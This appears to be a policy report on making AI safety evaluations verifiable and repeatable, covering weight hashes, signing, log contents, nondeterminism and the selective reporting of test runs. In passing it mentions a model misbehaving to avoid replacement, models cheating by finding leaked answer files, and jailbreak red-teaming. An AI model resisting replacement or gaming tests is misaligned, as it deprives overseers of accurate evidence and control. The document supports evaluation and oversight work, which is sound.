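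Some converters also use a calibration file, which records which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild one from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. Using the rebuilt file changed 141 of the converted model's 335 blocks of numbers. The developer therefore has to keep the original calibration file, not just the instructions for making it.

If the hypothetical developer compresses checkpoint A before testing it, the manifest should list the hashes of the original checkpoint and the compressed file that ran, along with the program, settings and calibration file used to compress it.

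### Versions with safeguards removed

Testers looking for dangerous abilities usually want a version that will not refuse. The European code gives evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version (one trained to carry out even harmful requests) if one exists.

Developers can produce such a version in two ways. They can switch off the external filters, which leaves the weights alone and changes one line of the manifest. Or they can train the model to stop refusing, which changes the weights and therefore the hashes. This training might also make the model slightly better or worse at hacking, so a helpful-only score is good evidence about checkpoint A but may differ from checkpoint A's own score.

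The invented developer might need four manifests: checkpoint A with filters, checkpoint A without them, a helpful-only relative of A, and checkpoint B as released. If it filed all four under the product's name, a 5% score from the filtered version could later be taken for the unfiltered version's score. The code partly prevents this. According to Samwald and colleagues, a Model Report must describe the versions on the market or in use, explain how their safeguards and risks differ, and include the system prompt. The report does not have to include a hash for any version.

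### Signing tools and how widely developers use them

Developers can use an existing format for the file list, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a model with its hash and covers the whole list with one signature. Signing therefore doesn't change the model files. The format also has an optional section for notes, but support for it had not yet been added at the time. Until it is, a developer can put its settings in a text file and sign that along with the weights.

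The format works with Sigstore, a system for signing software. Signers can use their own long-term keys or have Sigstore tie the signature to an account they log in to. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* instructions tell users of its Granite models to check that the signature came from a particular IBM email address.

Other formats record where a file came from. In-toto is a standard for signed statements about how software was made, and SLSA sorts production processes by maturity level, as *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains. A signed statement could record that a particular program turned checkpoint A into a compressed copy. The Coalition for Secure AI would also let people sign statements about a model's properties, including its test score. The hypothetical developer could sign a claim that the model with root hash 9d17b8e4 succeeded in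 20% of 1,200 attempts. This is close to what an official wants, but the signature only shows who made the claim.

A *bill of materials* is a list of a product's components. The main formats for software are SPDX and CycloneDX, both formal standards, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). Both have added fields for AI, although *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few organisations use them.

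The information available to fill these inventories is also sparse. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated inventories for 97,940 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Basic identifying fields were nearly always present, but the part covering evaluation, limitations and similar matters averaged about 20%. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, writes that these formats describe a model's history but provide no way to verify it cryptographically.

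Signing has spread unevenly. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model collections (0.21%). Signing changes is an older and more limited practice than signing the whole model. NVIDIA now signs every version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle site on a prototype that signs models automatically when people upload them. IBM still calls its signing experimental. Verification lags behind signing. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, operators still have to set up verification by hand when they download a model to serve it.

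These counts come from models that people can download, so they provide little evidence of how the leading companies label their internal checkpoints. The signing tools are also meant to protect users who trust the developer but worry that somebody else has tampered with the files. An official reading a safety report has to consider that the developer itself might have tested the wrong model or misreported the result. A signature helps the official mainly by committing the developer to one set of files.

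### Keeping the hash or keeping the weights

A hash identifies a file, but retesting a model requires the file itself. Suppose that in 2029 researchers find a much better way to draw out hacking ability, and an official wants to know whether the 20% score was far too low. If the developer has deleted checkpoint A, the official can use the manifest to identify the missing model but can't test what it could do.

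Retained weights without a hash are also unsatisfactory, because the official would have to take the developer's word that the file is the one from 2027. The two records are much more useful together. The configuration also matters, since old weights may not run properly without the old serving software.

Even a developer that relied on tests of 20 model versions a year, five for each of four models, would need only 40 more terabytes of storage annually, at 2 terabytes per version. Keeping a model available to customers is much more expensive because it ties up computing hardware, which a stored checkpoint needs only when somebody tests it again.

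Theft is a stronger objection to keeping the weights than cost, since a thief could run the model with no filters or monitoring, and a stolen helpful-only version would not refuse harmful requests. But the danger tends to shrink as the model ages. The European code exempts a model from its security commitment once a more capable model's weights are free to download, presumably because a thief would then have little reason to steal the older one. The case for deletion is therefore strongest soon after the test, when disputes about a new model are also most likely.

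At least one leading developer considers long-term storage of model weights practical. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on January 5, 2026, was its first to go through the full retirement process.

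Anthropic's reasons for the promise were research, users' attachment to old models, the models' possible welfare, and the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid replacement, not the needs of auditors. The promise would cover checkpoint B, which the public used. It does not mention checkpoints that a company tests but never deploys, so checkpoint A would probably fall outside it, as would a helpful-only version that existed only for testing.

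A reasonable compromise would be for developers to keep every checkpoint whose results appear in a safety report, encrypted and offline, for a fixed period or until a more capable model is freely available. Signatories to the European code are already expected to encrypt unreleased weights and keep a register of every device and location that holds them. Adding the root hash of the weights to each entry would take very little work. When a developer deletes a checkpoint, it should record the date, the reason and who approved the deletion, so that an investigator can tell a scheduled deletion from one made the week after a subpoena.

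## Recording an evaluation run so that it can be repeated

An official in 2029 who had the root hash of checkpoint A and a stored copy of its weights could load the right model. To repeat the hacking test, the official would also need most of what the evaluation log should contain.

### What belongs in the log

Two runs of the same test can use different questions. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public testing project, and compared the scores answer by answer with the official ones. For one benchmark, no comparison was possible because the same recipe had selected different questions. They traced this to a change in how the data-processing software ordered rows. A log therefore needs the identifier of every task as well as a version number for the *task set*.

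The answer format is also part of the task, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as the older o1, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and without that disclosure readers would have had no way to explain the discrepancy.

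Scores can also differ because of the code that runs the test. Published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the gap to different testing software. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. The scaffold also affects scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, switching from one scaffold to another substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

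The log should hold the prompts word for word and a list of the tools the model could use. Without the list, nobody can tell whether the model could have looked up the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that models may search online for benchmark answers or find solution files left in the test environment.

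The number of attempts affects what a score means. A hypothetical model might average 20% over three attempts at each of 400 tasks. An attacker with three tries would succeed on 20% of the tasks if the model solves the same 80 every time, but on 60% if it solves 240 tasks in exactly one of the three attempts each. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each attempt's result.

*Token and time limits* can hold a score down, so the log should record both the limits and why each attempt ended.

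For *elicitation*, testers should record every prompt and setting they tried, including the ones they discarded. The International Network advises them to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to reserve 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, or about 80 to 120 of the 400 in the invented example. If the developer tuned on all 400, its score might be too high, which for a dangerous capability would at least err towards caution. A developer that tried one prompt and stopped is more worrying, and without a record of the attempts, readers can't tell the two cases apart.

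The *grader* may be a program, a person or another model. In the hacking test, a program only has to look for the hidden string. Written answers about laboratory work are harder to mark, and some developers use a language model for this. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders gave higher scores to models from their own family. Nobody can check for that bias if the log omits the grader's name, version and instructions.

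Errors and exclusions alone can change the headline figure. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 attempts crashed because the practice server failed to start. The 240 successes are 20% of all attempts but 27% of the 900 that ran properly. Both figures are defensible, and a reader needs the crash records to know which one the developer chose. If the developer dropped a task, the log should record who decided to, why, and whether they had already seen the scores.

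*Full transcripts* reveal faults that no list of settings would. In the HELM comparison, the official records gave Pythia models zero on one reasoning benchmark. Batzner and colleagues found that the saved answers were blank because of a fault in how the models had been served. In the new runs, the models wrote answers and scored low, but above zero. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, describes using AI tools to search transcripts for cases where a model cheated. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from both the British and American government institutes, sets out a common method for analysing transcripts.

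The last entries are the *operator* and the *time*. If 300 attempts crashed, an investigator will want to question whoever ran the test. Companies change how they serve a model, so an undated run on a hosted service may be impossible to match to a particular version.

### How Inspect records a run

Testers don't have to design this file themselves. Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for each task set it runs, even when the run fails. Part of the log for the hypothetical test might look like this, using field names from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* and invented values:

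```
status                  success
task                    hacking-suite
task_version            2.1.0
dataset.samples         400
model                   checkpoint-a
revision.commit         84c1d7e
revision.dirty          false
packages                inspect_ai 0.3.285
config.epochs           3
config.token_limit      2000000
config.time_limit       7200
scorers                 flag_match
metadata.root_hash      9d17b8e4...
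metadata.operator       staff 2207
started_at              2027-02-08 10:02:11 UTC
completed_at            2027-02-09 03:47:50 UTC
results.total_samples   1200

SAMPLE ctf-117, epoch 2
  limit                 token
  error_retries         1
  scores.flag_match     incorrect
```

An "epoch" here is one pass through the tasks, so three epochs mean three attempts at each. The "commit" identifies a saved version of the testing code. If the "dirty" field is true, somebody had edited the code without saving a new version, so the commit does not identify exactly what ran. The entry for task 117 shows that Inspect retried the second attempt once after an error, and that the attempt then ended because the model used up its tokens.

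Inspect also records changes that people make during a run. If an engineer raises the time limit halfway through, the log can show who did it, when and why. Another field lists any "fallbacks", cases in which a different model took over. Without that list, a reader could attribute the whole score to one model when another produced part of it.

Inspect records the model by name but has no standard field for a hash of the weights or for the operator, so the developer in the example has added both under "metadata", which accepts any extra information. A tester can also switch off detailed logging of individual attempts. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that fail. Turning on the option that keeps them all would make sense for a safety test.

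Inspect's editing functions preserve the old score and record who changed it and why. But the log is an ordinary file that anyone with write permission could alter without using those functions, so it needs outside protection.

Inspect can export a run's settings to a file and use them to start the test again, though a later tester still needs the same model, tasks and code. The version of Inspect also matters, because testing software has bugs. In late 2026, UK AISI (2026) fixed a bug that could cause Inspect to read a truncated log as empty without raising an error.

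### What the reporting standards cover

NIST's AI 800-2 is a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and the International Network built on the draft in a document of its own in July. Both documents cover how to run a test, including how to choose tasks that measure the intended ability and how to make scores comparable between models. The network says testers should keep full logs and record the code's commit, the model version, the company serving the model and all relevant settings, because the logs may be useless later without these details. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run.

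STREAM is a set of 28 criteria for scoring the reports that developers publish. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details published elsewhere. A report can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

*Every Eval Ever* takes a third approach, a shared file format. Batzner and colleagues divide each record into the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the individual answers. Software converts logs from Inspect and two other popular testing tools into this format. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of substituting a default. This is a good choice because readers couldn't tell a default temperature that nobody checked from one that had been confirmed.

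The table compares the Inspect log with the network's guidance and STREAM.

| Information | Inspect log | International Network guidance | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Name, version and task identifiers | Version number for the evaluation | Number of tasks and how the developer chose any subset |
| Code and scaffold | Commit and software versions | Commit | Description of the scaffold |
| Prompts and tools | Full messages and tool calls | Prompt templates and interactions with the environment | Prompting method and description of tools |
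| Attempts and limits | Both, with the limit that ended each attempt | Number of trials and reasoning effort | Number of runs and, for full credit, resource limits |
| Elicitation tried | No dedicated field | Every change, the reason and the effect | Methods used |
| Grader | Name and settings | Grading model's transcripts and a check against human marks | Model used, instructions and any check against human marks |
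| Errors and exclusions | Errors, retries and invalidated attempts | Problems found and what testers did about them | Treatment of ambiguous questions and refusals |
| Full transcripts | Yes, unless switched off | Yes | No; one example question and answer |
| Operator and time | Time only | Time only | Neither |

A developer could therefore earn full marks under STREAM and then delete every transcript. A complete Inspect log would contain little about why the testers chose their settings. A good record would need both the automatic log and notes written by a person.

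### How published reports measure up

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then resolved their disagreements with the help of a third and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, but only eight were fully met by any. No report met the other seven, even partly.

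Individual tests scored lower than that combined figure. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another in the same report met 8 of 22. The best result in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google's it was 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

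The missing account of elicitation is the most serious of these gaps for anyone who wants to repeat a test. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may fear that disclosing it would help attackers or give away commercially valuable methods. They recommend having an independent body vouch for these details too, which seems a fair compromise.

The sample was tiny, and all three analysts had helped to write STREAM. The reports also came out before the standard, so the companies were not trying to comply with it. On the other hand, the authors chose reports with relatively good documentation. They had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed over time.

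Batzner and colleagues found similar gaps in a much broader dataset they gathered, with more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models in 31 reporting formats. When each format is weighted equally, only 23% of the results included the temperature setting and 27% included the service that ran the model. Without the weighting, 98% of results omitted the service. The caveats about the similar count in *Evaluation Cards* apply here too.

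### Why an exact repeat is difficult

Even a perfect log usually won't let anyone reproduce a transcript word for word. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times. It set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the token it ranked highest and in theory should have given the same answer every time. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

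All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of such a large number. If it instead subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the results can change which one is chosen.

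The order changes because a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up long sums. A tester's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines found that a chip repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

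The company then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This made the model slower. In a test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after the engineers improved one component.

A developer that tests on its own servers could accept that delay. An exact repeat would still require the same type of chip, the same software versions, and practice machines that behave identically. Under those conditions, the three attempts at each task would all be the same at temperature 0, which defeats the purpose of making three. The developer would have to use a higher temperature and record the "seed", the number that starts the random choices.

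Most testers will have to accept some variation between runs, and in a hacking task it can grow quickly. If the model enters one different command, the practice server replies differently, and the two attempts may never converge. "Repeatable" therefore has to mean that the second run's result falls within a stated range of the first.

The log contains what a tester needs to calculate that range. Suppose the invented model has a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt at 240 tasks and no chance on the other 160. If the attempts are independent, two runs of the same model on the same test will differ by less than about 2.9 percentage points 95% of the time, so a second score between 17.1% and 22.9% would be consistent with the original 20%. If the model instead always solves the same 80 tasks, every run will score 20%, and even a one-point change suggests that the model or the test has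 changed. A tester who has only the 20% score cannot tell which range applies.

That calculation covers a repeat of the same 400 tasks. For a claim about hacking ability in general, the margin must also account for the choice of tasks. In the second case, where the model always solves the same 80 tasks, the margin would be about 3.9 points either way if the 400 were a random sample of a much larger pool. In another document, AI 800-3, NIST describes statistical methods for estimating such uncertainty and applies them to results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

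### Tests that nobody can run again

Some of the most informative safety tests involve people. In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another uses ordinary resources such as internet search. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or weeks trying to make a model do something dangerous. Neither the International Network's guidance nor the main STREAM standard covers these methods.

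A developer can't repeat an uplift trial with the same people, since they have already learned the task. New volunteers may be more or less skilled, and the control group's search engine will have changed. The records have to make up for this:

- the plan for the trial and its analysis, dated before the first participant started
- how the developer recruited participants, what qualifications they had and how it assigned them to groups
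- the instructions, the time allowed and the exact model and tools available to each group
- every conversation with the model and everything participants handed in
- who dropped out, when and why
- the graders' instructions and individual marks, and whether they knew which group each answer came from

If the participants' work is kept on file, a new panel of experts could repeat the grading, which is often the most subjective part of a trial, without knowing who had used the model. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude 4 report described a controlled trial on planning and acquiring bioweapons, and that such evidence is worth less when outsiders can't examine the method.

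For red-teaming, the essential records are the experts' qualifications, the hours they worked and every conversation, including the failures. A finding of no serious problem means little if the experts had only an afternoon to look. In a fictional example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe a team that spent 240 hours developing methods to get past a model's safeguards, including 47 jailbreaking techniques. A later tester could replay the successful prompts on the stored model, but this would not show what a different expert might have found.

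### Dangers of the log itself

A complete log of a biological test may contain usable instructions for making a weapon, and a log of a hacking test may contain working attacks. Testers can encrypt the full version, give access to a few named people, and make a redacted copy for everyone else. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which the developer blacks out the pathogen and the method but leaves the structure of the question and the length of the answer visible, so a reader can still judge how difficult the task was. The redacted copy should include the hash of the full version so an authorised official can later confirm which file it came from.

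Logs also contain personal data. Uplift trials involve volunteers, and a model with internet access may pick up information about people unconnected with the test. The simplest precaution is to identify people in the log by number, such as "staff 2207", and store the list of names separately. European data protection law limits how long organisations may keep identifiable data without a good reason, so the list may need an earlier deletion date than the transcripts. Passwords in logs are another hazard. UK AISI designed Inspect to omit from the log the web addresses it sends notifications to, because these can contain secrets.

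The third danger is that a log can leak the test, because an Inspect log can hold each question next to its correct answer. If a copy got into training data, future models could score well from memory, and the test would lose its value. NIST now runs an evaluation programme that keeps its test data hidden from models in advance, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers with private questions need to guard the logs as carefully as the questions and keep both away from the teams that gather training data.

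### Who holds the log when an outsider runs the test

An outside evaluator usually reaches the model through the developer's servers, so every question and answer passes through the developer's systems. Appendix 3.5 of the European code's safety and security chapter bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. A developer that kept the questions could train on them, or learn to recognise the evaluator's next test.

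By default, the evaluator holds the transcripts, but it can't compute the hash of weights it never receives, and it may not know the numerical precision or the software on the servers. The developer has to supply the root hash and those settings at the time of the test, or the evaluator will have a detailed log of a model it can identify only by name.

The arrangement also leaves a gap in the retention rules, because the code's ten-year duty applies to signatories and an outside evaluator is generally not one. The evaluator might be a small company that closes in 2029. The contract for the test should therefore specify how long the evaluator keeps the log and who receives an encrypted copy if it shuts down. It should also specify whether the developer may see any of the transcripts, because the developer will need permission to include them if the random samples in the Model Report have to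 cover outside tests.

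## Selective keeping of test runs and how to prevent it

Suppose the fictional developer ran its hacking test ten times on checkpoint A, kept the log with the lowest score and deleted the other nine. The surviving log would have the correct root hash, genuine transcripts and a complete list of settings. An official who checked it for invented or altered entries would find none, but would still underestimate what the model can do.

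### How true entries can mislead

A developer can get the same effect without deleting a whole run. It can dismiss a run with an alarming score as a pilot or the result of a bug, then start again. It can test five neighbouring checkpoints and report only the lowest score. It can also drop some tasks. If the model solves 32% of 100 web-hacking tasks and 16% of 300 other tasks, its overall score is 20%. Excluding the web-hacking tasks as "unrepresentative" lowers that score to 16%.

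Stopping early is a subtler way to select results. Suppose the score on each pass through the tasks typically varies by 2 points around 20%. The developer checks the score after the first of three passes. If it is below 20%, the developer stops and reports it; otherwise, the developer finishes all three passes and reports the average. Over many tests, the reported scores would average about 19.5%.

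The developer can also choose the measure of success after the runs are finished. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one coding model ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Three different success rates are correct for those runs. The model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once, but only 15.5% all five times.

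Honest testers also discard runs, because practice servers crash, tools break, and models sometimes find answer files left on the test machine. But people look harder for faults in results they dislike. A team hoping for a low score may get 26%, read the transcripts, find a leaked answer and rerun the test. If the rerun gives 14%, the team may never notice that the command-line tool was broken. The team was right to discard the first run and has not lied, but its reported score is too low.

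In the European code, Samwald and colleagues instead ask developers to give testers enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score. They do not mention faults that raise one. That is a sensible priority for a safety test, where an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. But testers also have to fix leaked answers, which can raise scores, so an outsider can't treat every discarded high score as suspicious. Better signs of bad faith are a reason for discarding a run that someone wrote down only after seeing the score, a fault that does not appear in the transcripts, or an exclusion rule that the team applied only to high-scoring runs.

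### The lowest of ten runs

Assume that repeated runs follow a bell curve with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 18% and 22%. The expected lowest score is then

average − *d* × standard deviation,

where *d* depends only on the number of runs. For ten runs *d* is about 1.54, so the lowest score will on average be about 3.1 points below 20%, or 16.9%.

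Suppose the developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards at 18% or above. A single run has a 16% chance of falling below 18% by luck. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or about 82%.

| Runs | Expected lowest score | Chance that the lowest is below 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 40% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 58% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 82% |
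| 20 | 16.3% | 97% |

The expected lowest score first falls below the threshold at the fourth run. Keeping only the lowest score matters most when the true average is close to the threshold. If the threshold were 15%, a developer would have only about a 6% chance of getting a score below it in ten runs.

Two points is a realistic figure for some tests. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve set-ups ten times each, and each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One set-up averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8, and its lowest run scored 19.8%. Another averaged 20.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0, and its lowest run scored 18.2%. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can make programs run faster, the standard deviation over three rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, and one agent scored 20.72% with a standard deviation of 1.89.

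Luck affects the score less in a longer test. The invented run averages three attempts at each task. If the model has a one-in-three chance on 240 tasks and no chance on the rest, the standard deviation is only about 1.05 points, and the lowest of ten runs would be about 1.6 points below average. Luck also matters less when the model performs consistently. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks, and 48 of them received the same score every time. The overall score still had a standard deviation of 1.79 points, partly because each task in such a small set is worth 2 points.

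Choosing among different set-ups can shift a result much further than choosing among repeated runs of the same set-up. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which single combination to report.

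Repeating a test is still useful, and the harm comes from reporting one run and hiding the rest. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues imply that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. A developer that runs the hacking test ten times and reports the average has much better evidence than one that runs it once.

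### Evidence from a leaderboard

The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from about 2 million of these contests and found that companies could test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4.

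To see how much scores could differ by chance alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It also said that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. A simulation by Singh and colleagues had suggested large gains from private testing, although their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objected that they had picked the simulation's spread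 of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in.

Both sides had an interest, since many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena is probably right that the simulated gains were too large. But even by its own figure, picking the best of many tests inflates a score. Its solution of collecting fresh results after the choice is a good one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, keeps scores from before a release marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, but once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the site publishes the result.

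Companies on a leaderboard want high scores, whereas a developer usually benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability test. Repeating a test and keeping only the best result works the same way whether the developer wants a high score or a low one. The European code (Samwald and colleagues) lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for a negligible error. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the older model scored 18% and the new one's true average is 20%, ten attempts would again give about an 82% chance of at least one qualifying score. The code does require a safety margin for measurement error, which should help if the developer applies it honestly.

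The Arena data do not show that any company has hidden a bad safety result, and some companies may even want a high hacking score, for instance to sell a security product. But outsiders couldn't tell if a company had hidden a bad result. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and reporting AI tests, Carro, Burnell and colleagues note that recent safety reports from leading developers do not reveal whether the model was also tested on other, unreported benchmarks.

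### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has faced this problem for longer and has tried a remedy. In many countries, researchers running a clinical trial must register in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they then measure twenty things and present the one that came out well as the original aim, there is a record that can expose the switch.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how well this works. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. They compared each published article with the outcomes specified before the trial began, which they took from the protocol if they could get it and from the public registry if not. If the article declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. A second researcher checked each assessment and a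 senior researcher repeated it.

The articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The team found enough discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials to send the journal a correction letter. The journals published 23 of those letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

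Some editors argued, fairly, that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that plans made before a trial can turn out to be wrong. But the reporting rules allow changes as long as the authors disclose them. Two journals blamed a lack of space, which doesn't easily explain the 5.4 additions. One told Goldacre and colleagues that readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

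The sample covers six weeks at five journals, and an unreported outcome doesn't necessarily change a trial's conclusion. Much of the problem seems to have been misunderstanding, not fraud. The lesson for AI testing is that outsiders could count the discrepancies only because the registries existed, but registration did little to prevent them when nobody had the job of comparing the plan with the report. One trial had three conflicting sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, which is a good argument for having just one registry.

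### A run register and an advance plan

A developer could adapt the medical system to AI tests in five steps.

1. **Fix the plan.** Before the first full run, the team writes down the model's root hash, the tasks, the number of attempts, the scaffold, the scoring rule, the grounds for excluding a run, when testing will stop and which score would trigger extra safeguards. It also states how many pilot runs and prompts it has already tried.
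2. **Number each run before launch.** The testing software requests the next number from a *run register* and refuses to start without one. The entry records the time, the model, the version of the plan and whether the run is for debugging or for the final score. People outside the testing team control the numbering, so a missing number is visible.
3. **Give a reason for every exclusion.** The entry stays in the register with its score, the reason, the evidence in the transcripts and the name of whoever approved the decision. The team then checks the other runs for the same fault, including those with low scores.
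4. **Compare the register with the computing bills.** Someone outside the team checks whether the registered runs account for the computing time that the company paid for.
5. **Report every final run.** The published score is the average of the valid runs, together with the number of runs launched and excluded.

For checkpoint A with its filters off, part of the register might look like this:

| Number | Issued (UTC) | Purpose | What happened | Score | Counts? |
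|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | February 8, 09:31 | Debugging, 20 tasks | Practice server failed to start | None | No, labelled as debugging before launch |
| 142 | February 8, 09:58 | Final | Completed | 20.0% | Yes |
| 143 | February 9, 08:15 | Final | Command-line tool broke on 90 tasks | 15.8% | No, transcripts confirm the fault |
| 144 | February 10, 07:50 | Final | Completed | 22.0% | Yes |

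The reported score would be 21%. Without the register, the developer could have published 15.8% and never mentioned the broken tool.

Suppose a full run uses 500 chip-hours and the short debugging run used 25. The register then accounts for 1,525 chip-hours. If the bill for the same period shows 2,600, the difference is enough for two more full runs that nobody entered. The team then has to explain the gap, though the explanation might be innocent. The check needs to cover every account that can load the weights, since a test is small compared with training and would be easy to charge to another project.

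Researchers already lock plans in this way. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers put their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into a file before they collected any data, and wrote its SHA-256 hash into the header. If they later find a flaw, they issue a new version with its own hash and flag the change in the results. A safety team would also need to seal its register to protect it against later edits.

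A test plan is harder to rig if the team commits to it before the model exists. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, looked for prompts and settings that made models produce a false research finding, such as evidence of AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models. In about 73% of cases, a set-up that produced the false finding on one model failed to produce it on the next model released. In a preregistered test, six of seven such set-ups failed on the new model.

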